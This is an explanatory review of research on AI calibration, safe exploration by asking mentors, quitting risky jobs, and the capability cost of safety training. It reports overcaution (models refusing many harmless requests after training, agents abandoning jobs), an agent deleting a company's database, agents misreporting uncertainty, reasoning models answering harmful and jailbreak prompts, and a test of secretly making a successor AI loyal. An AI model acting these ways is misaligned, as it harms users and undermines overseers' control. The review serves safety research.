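*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about pictures. On the hardest part of POPE, a test that asks whether a picture contains a given object, calibration error was 0.272 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.085 after the paper's method. Scores on two tests of general ability stayed essentially the same. If the model's confidence is below 50%, the system enlarges the most relevant part of the picture and looks again, and it declines to answer only if it is still unsure. A system that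 can get more information in this way may avoid an error without leaving the question unanswered.

### From test questions to harmful actions

A system that makes fewer confident errors is safer when people act on its answers. In the 100-question example, a person who trusted every answer would be misled 3 times instead of 31. The experiments suggest that a developer can get much of this benefit with little or no loss of the model's underlying ability, if the reward is sound.

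Dangerous actions require more precise confidence estimates than these methods have yet been shown to produce. In the earlier "old_backup" example, deleting the folder gained 20 units if it was junk and lost 2,000 if it was not. With that penalty (k = 100), the agent should delete only if it is more than 99% sure. He et al. tested thresholds only up to 95%. RLCR's best result was an average calibration error of 3 points. With an error of that size, an agent that is 99.5% sure could be right only 96.5% of the time, and it would then lose about 51 units per deleted folder on average.

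Nearly all the evidence also comes from short questions with known answers, because the reward requires a program or another model to mark each response right or wrong. Tan and colleagues note that marking errors can carry over into a model's confidence, and that their theory does not yet cover answers that deserve partial credit. There is no answer key for tidying a company's drive, and the damage from a bad deletion may not be discovered until the next audit. An agent also has to decide partway through a job whether to stop or ask, which these tests did not require.

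The experiments also provide no evidence about harmful intentions. The rewards depend on whether an answer is correct and how well the model predicted that, so they give a model no incentive to consider how people will use the answer. For example, a well-calibrated model could help someone plan a burglary and accurately estimate that the plan had an 80% chance of working.

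## Can an agent learn to act well without risking irreversible harm?

A language model that gets a training question wrong loses some reward and moves on to the next one, but an agent that learns on the job may not get another attempt. To find out which actions work best, it has to try some that it knows little about, and a few of those may do irreversible damage.

Suppose an agent has 100 levers it has never pulled. One is far more useful than the others, and each has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm the first time the agent pulls it. If the agent tries them all, it avoids harm with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If it stops after ten, it avoids harm with probability 0.90, but there is only a 10% chance that the best lever was among them.

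Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem of irreversible harm by assuming that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. This assumption holds for a video game that can be restarted, but not for a firm that has lost its database and its backups.

### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study what happens to a thorough learner without that assumption. Their agents are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every environment a computer could simulate, an agent's expected future reward approaches the best it could still get from its current position. This requirement is fairly weak. An agent that has fallen into a pit with no way out satisfies it, because nothing it could do there would be better.

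Even so, the requirement is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under one assumption, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

The proof depends on possibilities that the agent can never rule out. Suppose the agent has tried a plan 50 times with poor results and never tries it again. Some environment that a computer could simulate matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives the highest possible reward forever after the 51st attempt. An agent that never makes that attempt would always get less reward than it could in this environment, which contradicts the guarantee. It therefore has to make the 51st attempt, and by the same reasoning the 52nd, and so on forever. If the plan has at least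 a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

The assumption, called No Heaven, is that the agent never approaches a position in which it receives nearly the maximum reward forever. An agent in such a position could stop exploring because it would have nothing better to look for. The assumption seems mild for the real world, and the result holds without it for every asymptotically optimal agent known when the paper appeared.

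An agent is incapacitated, in this sense, if after some point it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with more than a negligible chance of success. Cohen and colleagues chose the word because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has such an opportunity. They note that mental hospitals treat even pens as a danger. But the term also covers an agent whose owner has put the dangerous tools out of reach. The theorem applies to any event so, for example, a clean-up agent with this guarantee will sooner or later wipe the company's accounts unless something cuts off its access to them.

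No deployed system has such a guarantee, and the theorem is about infinite time, so it does not predict what current agents will do. But it gives designers a reason not to aim for an agent that is sure to find the best behaviour everywhere by exploring on its own.

An agent that maximises expected reward can avoid this problem by giving up the guarantee. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the moment will never come. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent does best to stop trying, although it may miss a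 large reward.

### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that keeps exploring by handing control to a mentor, such as a human expert, and watching. The rest of the time, it takes whatever action it expects to bring the most reward.

Mentee decides when to hand control to its mentor by estimating how far watching the mentor would shift its beliefs. If it is evenly split between two theories about an archiving command, and watching the mentor would settle the question, it expects to gain 1 bit of information. If it is already 99% sure of one theory, it expects to gain only 0.08 bits. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over. It considers mentoring periods of many lengths, since some lessons take a long time to emerge.

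The guarantee is that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its probability of handing over to the mentor falls to zero. This probability falls because Mentee has a limited amount to learn. If its initial uncertainty amounts to 1,000 bits, it can expect to gain a whole bit of information at most 1,000 times.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave 1 point three-quarters of the time, while an agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

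The full version of Mentee needs beliefs about every computable environment, which no real machine could maintain, and the guarantee sets no limit on how long Mentee will take to reach the mentor's level. Also, only its exploration is safe, so if Mentee wrongly believes that a new command is harmless and profitable, it will run the command without asking.

### Treating the unprecedented as fatal

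*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to close this gap. The agent also has a mentor, but it assumes the worst when it acts alone. It selects its theories of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those theories.

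Suppose the clean-up agent has never purged old snapshots of the company's drive, and it has three theories about what would happen if it did. On a scale from 0 to 1, leaving the snapshots alone is worth 0.5 under all three.

| Theory | Probability | Value of purging |
|---|---|---|
| Purging is harmless | 80% | 0.9 |
| Purging slows the system down | 15% | 0.6 |
| Purging ends all future reward | 5% | 0 |

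Purging has an expected value of 0.81, so an agent that maximises expected reward will do it. A pessimistic agent with β at 90% will too, because the two more likely theories cover 95% of its belief and purging is worth at least 0.6 under both. With β at 96%, the agent must also consider the fatal theory, so it will leave the snapshots alone. This is a trade-off between capability and safety, because the agent gives up 0.31 in expected value to avoid a 5% chance of losing everything.

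This agent hands control to the mentor when it thinks the mentor might do much better than its own pessimistic plan, or when every plan looks worthless. If the mentor purges the snapshots and nothing terrible follows, the agent can drop the theory that purging them would be disastrous. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

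Their safety theorem uses the same device as the proof about asymptotically optimal agents, but in reverse. For any event that has never happened, there is a theory that agrees with all the agent's experience but predicts that reward will stop for ever once the event happens. No experience can count against this theory more than against the true one until the event occurs. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it under consideration and sees no value in causing the event. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, though detecting it must not take more computation than the agent's theories allow. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most:

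(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true theory, and c is the weight of the fatal version relative to the true one. If w is one in a million and c is 0.01, β has to be 0.9999999999 to keep the risk below 1%. If the agent first watches the mentor long enough to raise w to 0.5, β only has to be 0.99995.

A very pessimistic agent is just as cautious about good events, so it would let the mentor be the first to install a better backup system. It can still outperform the mentor by making better use of familiar actions. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. The theorem does not rule out a disaster caused by the mentor, and it no longer covers an event that has happened before. Like Mentee, the full version of this agent needs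 far more computation than any computer could provide.

### How many questions does an agent have to ask?

Benjamin Plaut's group at Berkeley has worked on a simpler approach, in which the agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent handles a long series of cases, and each action carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning irreparable damage. The agent can ask a mentor what to do. The researchers compare its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe with the mentor's.

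They assume local generalisation, which means that the mentor's advice about one case is nearly as good in a similar case:

added risk from reusing the advice ≤ L × distance between the two cases

L is a constant. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so the same advice should work for both.

Local generalisation limits the harm from each mistake, but that alone does not prevent catastrophe. Suppose a drive has 10,000 kinds of folder, each with its own safe archiving method, and the answer for one kind reveals nothing about the others. Each use of the wrong method adds an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. The agent has to archive a million folders, evenly divided among the kinds, and asks 1,000 questions. It must then guess for at least 900,000 folders and will get about half of them wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly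 1 in 77,000, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks about a shrinking share of its cases becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of cases grows.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough for standard methods to learn when mistakes are harmless. One algorithm for this setting uses a standard learning method to choose each action, but the agent takes that action only if the mentor has recommended it in a sufficiently similar case. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor. The learning method keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. If the agent makes 300 mistakes and each adds at most a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, the total added risk is at most 3%. As the number of cases grows, both the total added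 risk and the share of cases in which the agent asks approach zero.

That paper deals only with avoiding catastrophe, which an agent might do without being very useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that must also earn reward and whose actions determine which situations it faces next. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, and nobody resets it after a mistake. The paper proves that the agent still performs nearly as well as the mentor in the long run and asks for help less and less often. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a limited number of possible situations, so an agent that ran for long enough could ask about all of them.

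As a step in their proof, Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe across all the environments in their model must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. Roughly speaking, an agent that never makes an irreversible mistake can still reach the good situations that the mentor would have reached. In this model, safety does not have to reduce performance, as long as the mentor performs well enough.

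The mentor's time is a different matter. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the number of questions over T steps grows roughly in proportion to:

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The agent's total reward shortfall relative to the mentor grows at about the same rate. The table applies the formula to a million steps and ignores constant factors, so it shows how quickly the number of questions grows, but not how many a real agent would ask.

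| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Questions in a million steps | How much longer the agent must run to halve its rate of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 16 times |
| 2 | 100,000 | 64 times |
| 10 | 534,000 | 4.2 million times |
| 100 | 934,000 | 6 × 10⁶⁰ times |

Suppose a clean-up agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and each question it asks takes an employee two minutes to answer. Answering the questions takes about an hour a day at the rate in the first row, but almost 18 hours at the rate in the third, so in that case the employee would do better to tidy the drive alone.

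Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect the agent would ask considerably fewer questions if it had examples to learn from before it starts. Today's language models begin with much relevant knowledge, so they might need to ask far fewer questions, but the theorem does not cover these models.

### When the mentor is wrong or absent

All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they mean little if the mentor is poor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with each decision has a 63% chance of causing at least one over 10,000 decisions, and an agent that matches it perfectly has the same risk. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

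How the agent asks also matters. In these models, the mentor shows what they would do, but in practice agents often ask for approval, as in "May I delete old_backup?" Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions they would never carry out themselves. The busy reviewer who approves deletions by folder name might look inside a folder before deleting it personally. Asking "How would you handle this folder?" is therefore probably safer, though it takes more of the employee's time.

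A mentor may also be too slow or too busy to help right away. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* recommends that an agent act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing. Doing nothing suits a clean-up agent better than a car on a motorway. Plaut argues that people should not deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to lead some companies to do so anyway.

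For such cases, Plaut describes his 2026 result with Liaw on learning without a mentor. At each step, the agent either follows its trained policy or abstains, which is safe but earns no reward. It follows the policy first in familiar situations and then in less familiar ones, so that its mistakes stay small. Its average reward per step approaches that of the best possible rule for deciding when to abstain. The proof requires that danger increase gradually as situations become less familiar. Computer systems often break that condition, since a command that clears a test database may differ by a single word from a command that destroys the real database.

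An agent might also choose not to ask. Plaut accepts that an agent with goals of its own would probably misreport its uncertainty. He intends his approach for training agents and does not expect it to catch such an agent after deployment. He hopes, as in the off-switch game, that an agent uncertain about its objective will have a reason to ask about it.

### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

Plaut's theorems about asking for help assume that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. Existing methods are far from exact. If the agent that deleted PocketOS's database believed it was affecting only a test copy, the situation seemed familiar to it, and a rule to ask for help in unfamiliar situations would not have helped.

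Researchers have shown this difficulty under controlled conditions in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent jumps over walls, gaps and enemies to collect a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learns to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin elsewhere, the agent skilfully goes past it to the right-hand wall. It could not have learned from its training whether the goal was the coin or the wall.

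Plaut and his collaborators let such an agent hand control to an expert for the rest of the level. They compared several rules for when to do so, adjusting each to ask for help more or less often. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is too subtle a change for these methods to detect.

Two simple rules worked best, though with only moderate success. Under the first, the agent asks when its most likely action has a low probability. Under the second, it asks with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer a level goes on without success, the more likely the agent is to have asked. The second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were to delete something, the agent might finish deleting it before asking.

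Language models offer a somewhat better signal. Plaut and his colleagues gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. In models trained for chat, these probabilities did not match how often the answers were right, and more capable models were no better. But right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, and this difference was clearer in more capable models.

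An agent can use a signal like this to decide when to ask for help, even if the signal is badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. A developer who sees the pattern can have the model ask for help whenever the probability is below 0.85. The developer has to find that threshold by testing, and it may no longer work in a new kind of situation, which is when the agent most needs it. Like most tests of calibration, this test also used short questions, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent can predict how a long job will turn out.

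### Letting language-model agents quit

In a 2025 experiment that Plaut summarises, he and his colleagues tested 12 language models on the same 144 simulated jobs he later used to study safety training. The agents had no expert to ask, so an agent that thought a job too risky could only quit. Each model did every job three times, once with the standard instructions, once with an added sentence saying that it could quit at any time, and once with detailed instructions on when to quit. The detailed instructions told the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or lacked the information or knowledge to act safely.

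The table shows the average change in the scores for safety and helpfulness, each out of 3, compared with the standard instructions.

| Added instruction | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| The agent must quit in specified situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

With the detailed instructions, the models gained about 13 times as much in safety as they lost in helpfulness. The proprietary models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI gained the most in safety, 0.64 on average, but some of them also lost more helpfulness than the open models. On this evidence, many models can already recognise some of the risks in a job but do not act on them unless they have explicit permission to stop.

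This trade-off is much better than the one Plaut found when he trained models on the same tasks, where gains in safety usually came with clear losses in helpfulness. The scoring may explain some of the difference. Unlike the training study, this experiment may have given reckless agents lower helpfulness scores, in which case quitting would have reduced their scores by less. The models and methods also differed.

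Plaut also points out that the experiment does not show whether the option to quit made the agents safer or whether any reminder to be careful would have done the same. He plans to compare the two. All the results come from a single benchmark, and even with an average loss of 0.03, an agent could have abandoned some jobs for no good reason.

The helpfulness score also leaves out the work that quitting creates for people. Suppose an agent quits 10 jobs and an employee needs 20 minutes to finish each one, or 200 minutes in total. If a two-minute answer would have let the agent finish each job safely, asking would have taken only 20 minutes. Quitting is still the better choice when nobody is available to answer, or when the person who answers knows no more about the risk than the agent does.

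## How much ability does safety training cost a language model?

Safety training changes a model's parameters. Since the model uses the same parameters for arithmetic and code, training it to refuse requests for help with burglary can make it worse at algebra. Measured losses in ability range from more than 30 percentage points to almost nothing, and in one OpenAI experiment the safer model was also better at science and programming. Much of this variation comes from how developers do the training.

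### Early reports of a tax

Anthropic researchers were writing about an alignment tax by 2021. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that models did slightly worse on some language tasks after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Young recounts in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026). In RLHF, people compare a model's responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

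The same year, Anthropic reported that training models to be helpful and harmless reduced the ability of those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved the ability of larger ones. Anthropic's explanation was that large models can learn to behave well, as they learn other skills, without forgetting earlier ones. For a while it seemed that the loss of ability might disappear as models grew.

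### The dispute over reasoning models

The trade-off reappeared with reasoning models. Developers often make one by training an ordinary chat model on long worked solutions, which can weaken the model's refusals. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a Qwen chat model with 32 billion parameters to s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from it. The reasoning model averaged 63.4% accuracy on three hard benchmarks, up from 40.8% for the chat model, but it also gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions, up from 16.7%. Safety training for a reasoning model is therefore partly a way to restore refusals that the original chat model already had.

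Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, found similar weaknesses in 12 reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1-7B, for example, responded safely to 36.4% of the 310 forbidden requests in the StrongReject test, and to 49.6% of 250 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Forcing DeepSeek's models to skip their reasoning made them safer without training, but this gives up the main advantage of a reasoning model. The researchers therefore built SafeChain, a set of safety examples with long chains of thought, and trained two reasoning models on it. They reported that both became safer and kept their performance on six maths and coding benchmarks, improving on some.

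SafeChain training seems to have improved safety modestly. In later tests reported in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026), it raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average share of safe responses from 51.7% to 59.3%.

Huang and colleagues got a different result for accuracy. They trained s1.1-32B with five passes through 1,000 harmful requests from SafeChain. In a separate run, they used 1,000 examples from their own dataset, DirectRefusal, in which a refusal immediately follows a short, fixed piece of reasoning.

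| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain halved harmful answers and lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the reasoning training had added. Accuracy probably fell this far because DirectRefusal's thousand examples of very short reasoning taught the model to reason less on every task, including maths.

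SafeChain had different effects on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. DeepSeek's lost only 1.0 point on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8.1 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues present their results as a trade-off, but LIMO became less accurate without becoming safer.

The DeepSeek result may explain much of the disagreement between the two papers. SafeChain's examples came from another DeepSeek model, so their style was probably similar to this model's own. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data does less damage when it resembles a model's own output. The two teams also used different benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues used a small sample of SafeChain. Some of the gap may be noise, since a 10-point loss on AIME 2024 amounts to three of its 30 problems.

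The harmfulness score also has problems. It counts only harm, so it rewards needless refusals, and its questions include "what is the f word in spanish?" After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer that question but no longer gave the right word.

### Rewriting safety examples in the model's own words

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether unfamiliar data causes the damage. Before training a model on a safety example, they had that model rewrite the example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task, they used the original.

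Researchers trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, on three safety datasets, with and without rewriting. Before safety training, the model's average reasoning accuracy was 57.8% and its average safety score was 38.3%.

| Safety dataset | Accuracy, original examples | Accuracy, rewritten examples | Safety, original examples | Safety, rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
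| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the examples recovered 77% of the lost accuracy with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1, with little or no loss of safety. The remaining gap in accuracy was between 9 and 16 points. Accuracy fell as Xie and colleagues added more of the original examples, and rose as they replaced a larger share with rewritten ones.

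This is good evidence that the form of the examples matters, though familiarity may not be the whole explanation. Rewriting DirectRefusal also replaces one fixed piece of reasoning with more varied text, which could help by itself. The accuracy figures also need some caution, because the test limited each response to 5,000 tokens and s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, even before safety training. That is half the score of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

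Xie and colleagues also found that 10 examples were enough to produce effective refusals. The model could probably already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and needed only a few examples to start refusing them. If so, developers who train on thousands of refusals may be reducing their models' abilities more than necessary.

### Keeping safety updates away from other skills

Another approach leaves the examples unchanged and restricts how training can change the model. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called NSPO that allows only changes that don't affect how the model handles general tasks.

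Suppose one part of a network computes 3x + 2y from two inputs, and y is always 0 when the model does maths. Training can replace the 2 with any other number without affecting the model's maths. If y is 1 when someone asks how to build a bomb, the same change can make the model more likely to refuse.

A real layer has thousands of inputs, which it multiplies by a matrix of weights, W. If the columns of a matrix K are the inputs that general tasks produce, Niu and colleagues look for a change Δ such that:

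ΔK = 0, so that (W + Δ)K = WK

Mathematicians call the set of such changes a null space. Niu and colleagues prove that the method preserves the model's abilities while improving safety, and report no loss of accuracy in maths, coding or following instructions. They needed only 40% of a public set of safety examples. Young describes the results slightly less favourably, citing losses under 1% on most benchmarks and up to 2.67% on maths and coding. Small losses are not surprising, because the protection is exact only for the inputs in K, and a new maths problem may produce inputs outside K.

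Sun and colleagues apply a related restriction at each step of reinforcement learning. They calculate the change s that would most improve safety and the change r that would most improve reasoning. If the two pull in opposite directions (s·r < 0), they remove the conflicting part of s:

corrected s = s − (s·r / r·r) × r

For example, if reasoning improves upwards, safety training might move the model 3 units right and 2 units down. The method would keep the move right and drop the move down. This fully protects reasoning only when the steps are very small. With larger steps, some damage can build up, but Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much.

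Sun and colleagues also train the model on reasoning problems and safety examples together, using four safety rewards. The model earns these for examining whether a request is harmful, keeping harmful material out of both its reasoning and its answer, making its answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering useful advice when it refuses. They call the rewards verifiable, but another language model, GPT-4o, scores the responses, which is less certain than checking the answer to an arithmetic problem.

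| DeepSeek model | Safety before | Safety after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.4% | 73.8% |

(The paper prints 65.8 for the 14-billion model's original safety score, but its individual results average 60.8.)

Average accuracy barely changed, although the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on one coding benchmark. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The share of its responses with safe reasoning rose from 38% to 73% on a test of hidden risks, while its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

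Removing the conflicting part of the safety change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score only modestly, from 90.6% to 93.1%. Even ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lowered this model's average accuracy by less than 4 points, far less than the loss from DirectRefusal in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

The accuracy figures also leave out a large rise in refusals of harmless requests. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that sounded harmful before training and 47.7% after it. Judging by its safety scores, this is the version in the table above. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, the refusal rate fell to 22.3%, and the average safety score on two tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. A developer who tested only maths, coding and general knowledge would conclude that safety training had barely reduced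 the model's ability, even though it might refuse an innocent question about killing a computer process.

### Teaching good behaviour earlier and more broadly

All these methods add safety to a finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to add it during pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of these models, about 1% of the pretraining text was invented news articles, research papers, science fiction and other documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations.

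They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations, such as one in which an AI system could secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The extra documents reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions about topics the documents had not specifically covered. Much of the difference remained after the usual training for chat and safety. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the extra documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

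Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when Tice and colleagues added the documents throughout pretraining. When they added them only in the last tenth or the last hundredth, it fell to 47%, and most of the safety benefit remained. The model trained on the documents throughout fell from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physical reasoning, but it followed instructions as well as before. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on specialised chips, so the team could not repeat the runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task.

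The best result for capability comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded 15 traits. Several of these traits concern acting with limited knowledge, such as expressing uncertainty, staying open to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk.

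In one conversation, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, but changing them requires new firmware, and most of the robots are busy. A good response is to look for a way to avoid the update and, if there isn't one, to update only a few robots that are charging and prepare to undo the change.

The comparison model had the same amount of training, all of it on the usual data. The model whose training included the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and beneficial behaviour, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three. The capability scores also rose.

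| Test | Usual training | With 5% beneficial-trait data | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | Yes |
| HMMT (competition maths) | 66.2% | 71.0% | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 23.4% | 30.5% | Yes |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% | No |

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness. This model did not improve significantly on ten representative tests of alignment and health advice, so the other model's gains on those tests came from its reward and not just from the new conversations.

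The added caution raised refusals in everyday chats from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals do not explain most of the safety gain, because the more cautious model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that neither model had refused.

This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that one change can improve both capability and safety. Accuracy rose here, whereas rewards for calibrated confidence had left it almost unchanged. But the results are OpenAI's own, and the paper does not establish why training a model in honesty and caution should improve its programming.

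### The angle between safety and ability

Young offers a mathematical account of when a tax should occur. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer, and that moving it in another makes the model better at, say, maths. The tax then depends on the angle α between the two directions. For a single ability, Young defines:

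tax rate = cos² α

The tax rate is 0.5² = 0.25 when the safety direction is 60 degrees from the ability direction, and 0 when they are at right angles. With several abilities, it is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the ability directions span.

A tax rate of 0.25 does not mean that the model loses a quarter of its ability. Training can move the model only a limited distance B before it stops resembling the original. The most safety it can gain with no change in ability is:

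B × √(1 − tax rate)

At 60 degrees this is 0.87B, so training can get 87% of the possible safety gain without any effect on maths.

Squaring also removes the sign, so the tax rate can be the same whether moving towards safety improves maths or makes it worse. For example, the rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees. At 60 degrees, the two directions partly agree, and moving straight towards safety improves maths. At 120 degrees, they partly conflict, and the same movement makes maths worse. The table follows from Young's definitions, with B equal to 1.

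| Angle | Tax rate | Change in ability from moving straight towards safety | Safety gain available with ability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In Young's equations, safety and ability rise together at an angle of zero, and the hardest case is 180 degrees. Young's text instead describes an angle near zero as the hardest case, in which nearly every gain in safety brings an equal loss of ability. Young also discusses a negative tax, but a developer can't tell from the tax rate alone whether to expect one.

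The theory also predicts that part of the tax shrinks as models grow. A model has to fit many skills into a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated skills overlap by accident. If m unrelated abilities point in random directions in d dimensions, this overlap adds about m/d to the tax rate. For 100 abilities, that is 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Young expects the tax on arithmetic and translation to shrink as models grow. The tax on persuasive writing and chemistry should remain, because manipulating people and making poisons use the same knowledge as legitimate work.

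The theory assumes that safety and ability correspond to straight directions, that the developer has found the right safety direction, that training changes the model only slightly, and that average behaviour matters more than the worst case. Young proposes measuring the angles between these directions before training and checking whether the predicted losses occur, but reports no such measurements. The theory is consistent with earlier findings, including NSPO's, but Young does not count these as evidence because many other theories would fit them too.

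Even if the theory is right, it describes the best possible change to a model, and actual training may do much worse. The same model lost 39 points after training on DirectRefusal but only 9 after training on a version whose examples Xie and colleagues had reworded.

### Forgetting and real conflict

Most of the losses in these experiments look like forgetting. A model doesn't have to be bad at algebra to refuse harmful requests, and the AIME contains no problems that a safe model should refuse. When better examples or more careful updates restore the lost accuracy, a flaw in the training caused the original loss.

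A real conflict occurs when a user wants something that safety forbids. Suppose a company's employees send a model 1,000 requests, of which 950 are legitimate and 50 ask for private files they have no right to see. Before safety training, the model completes 90% of the legitimate requests and all 50 of the others, for a total of 855 + 50 = 905. After careless safety training, it refuses the 50 and completes only 80% of the legitimate requests, or 760. Better training could bring the total back up to 855, because the 95 lost requests are ones the model forgot how to do, but no training can recover the other 50 and keep the files private.

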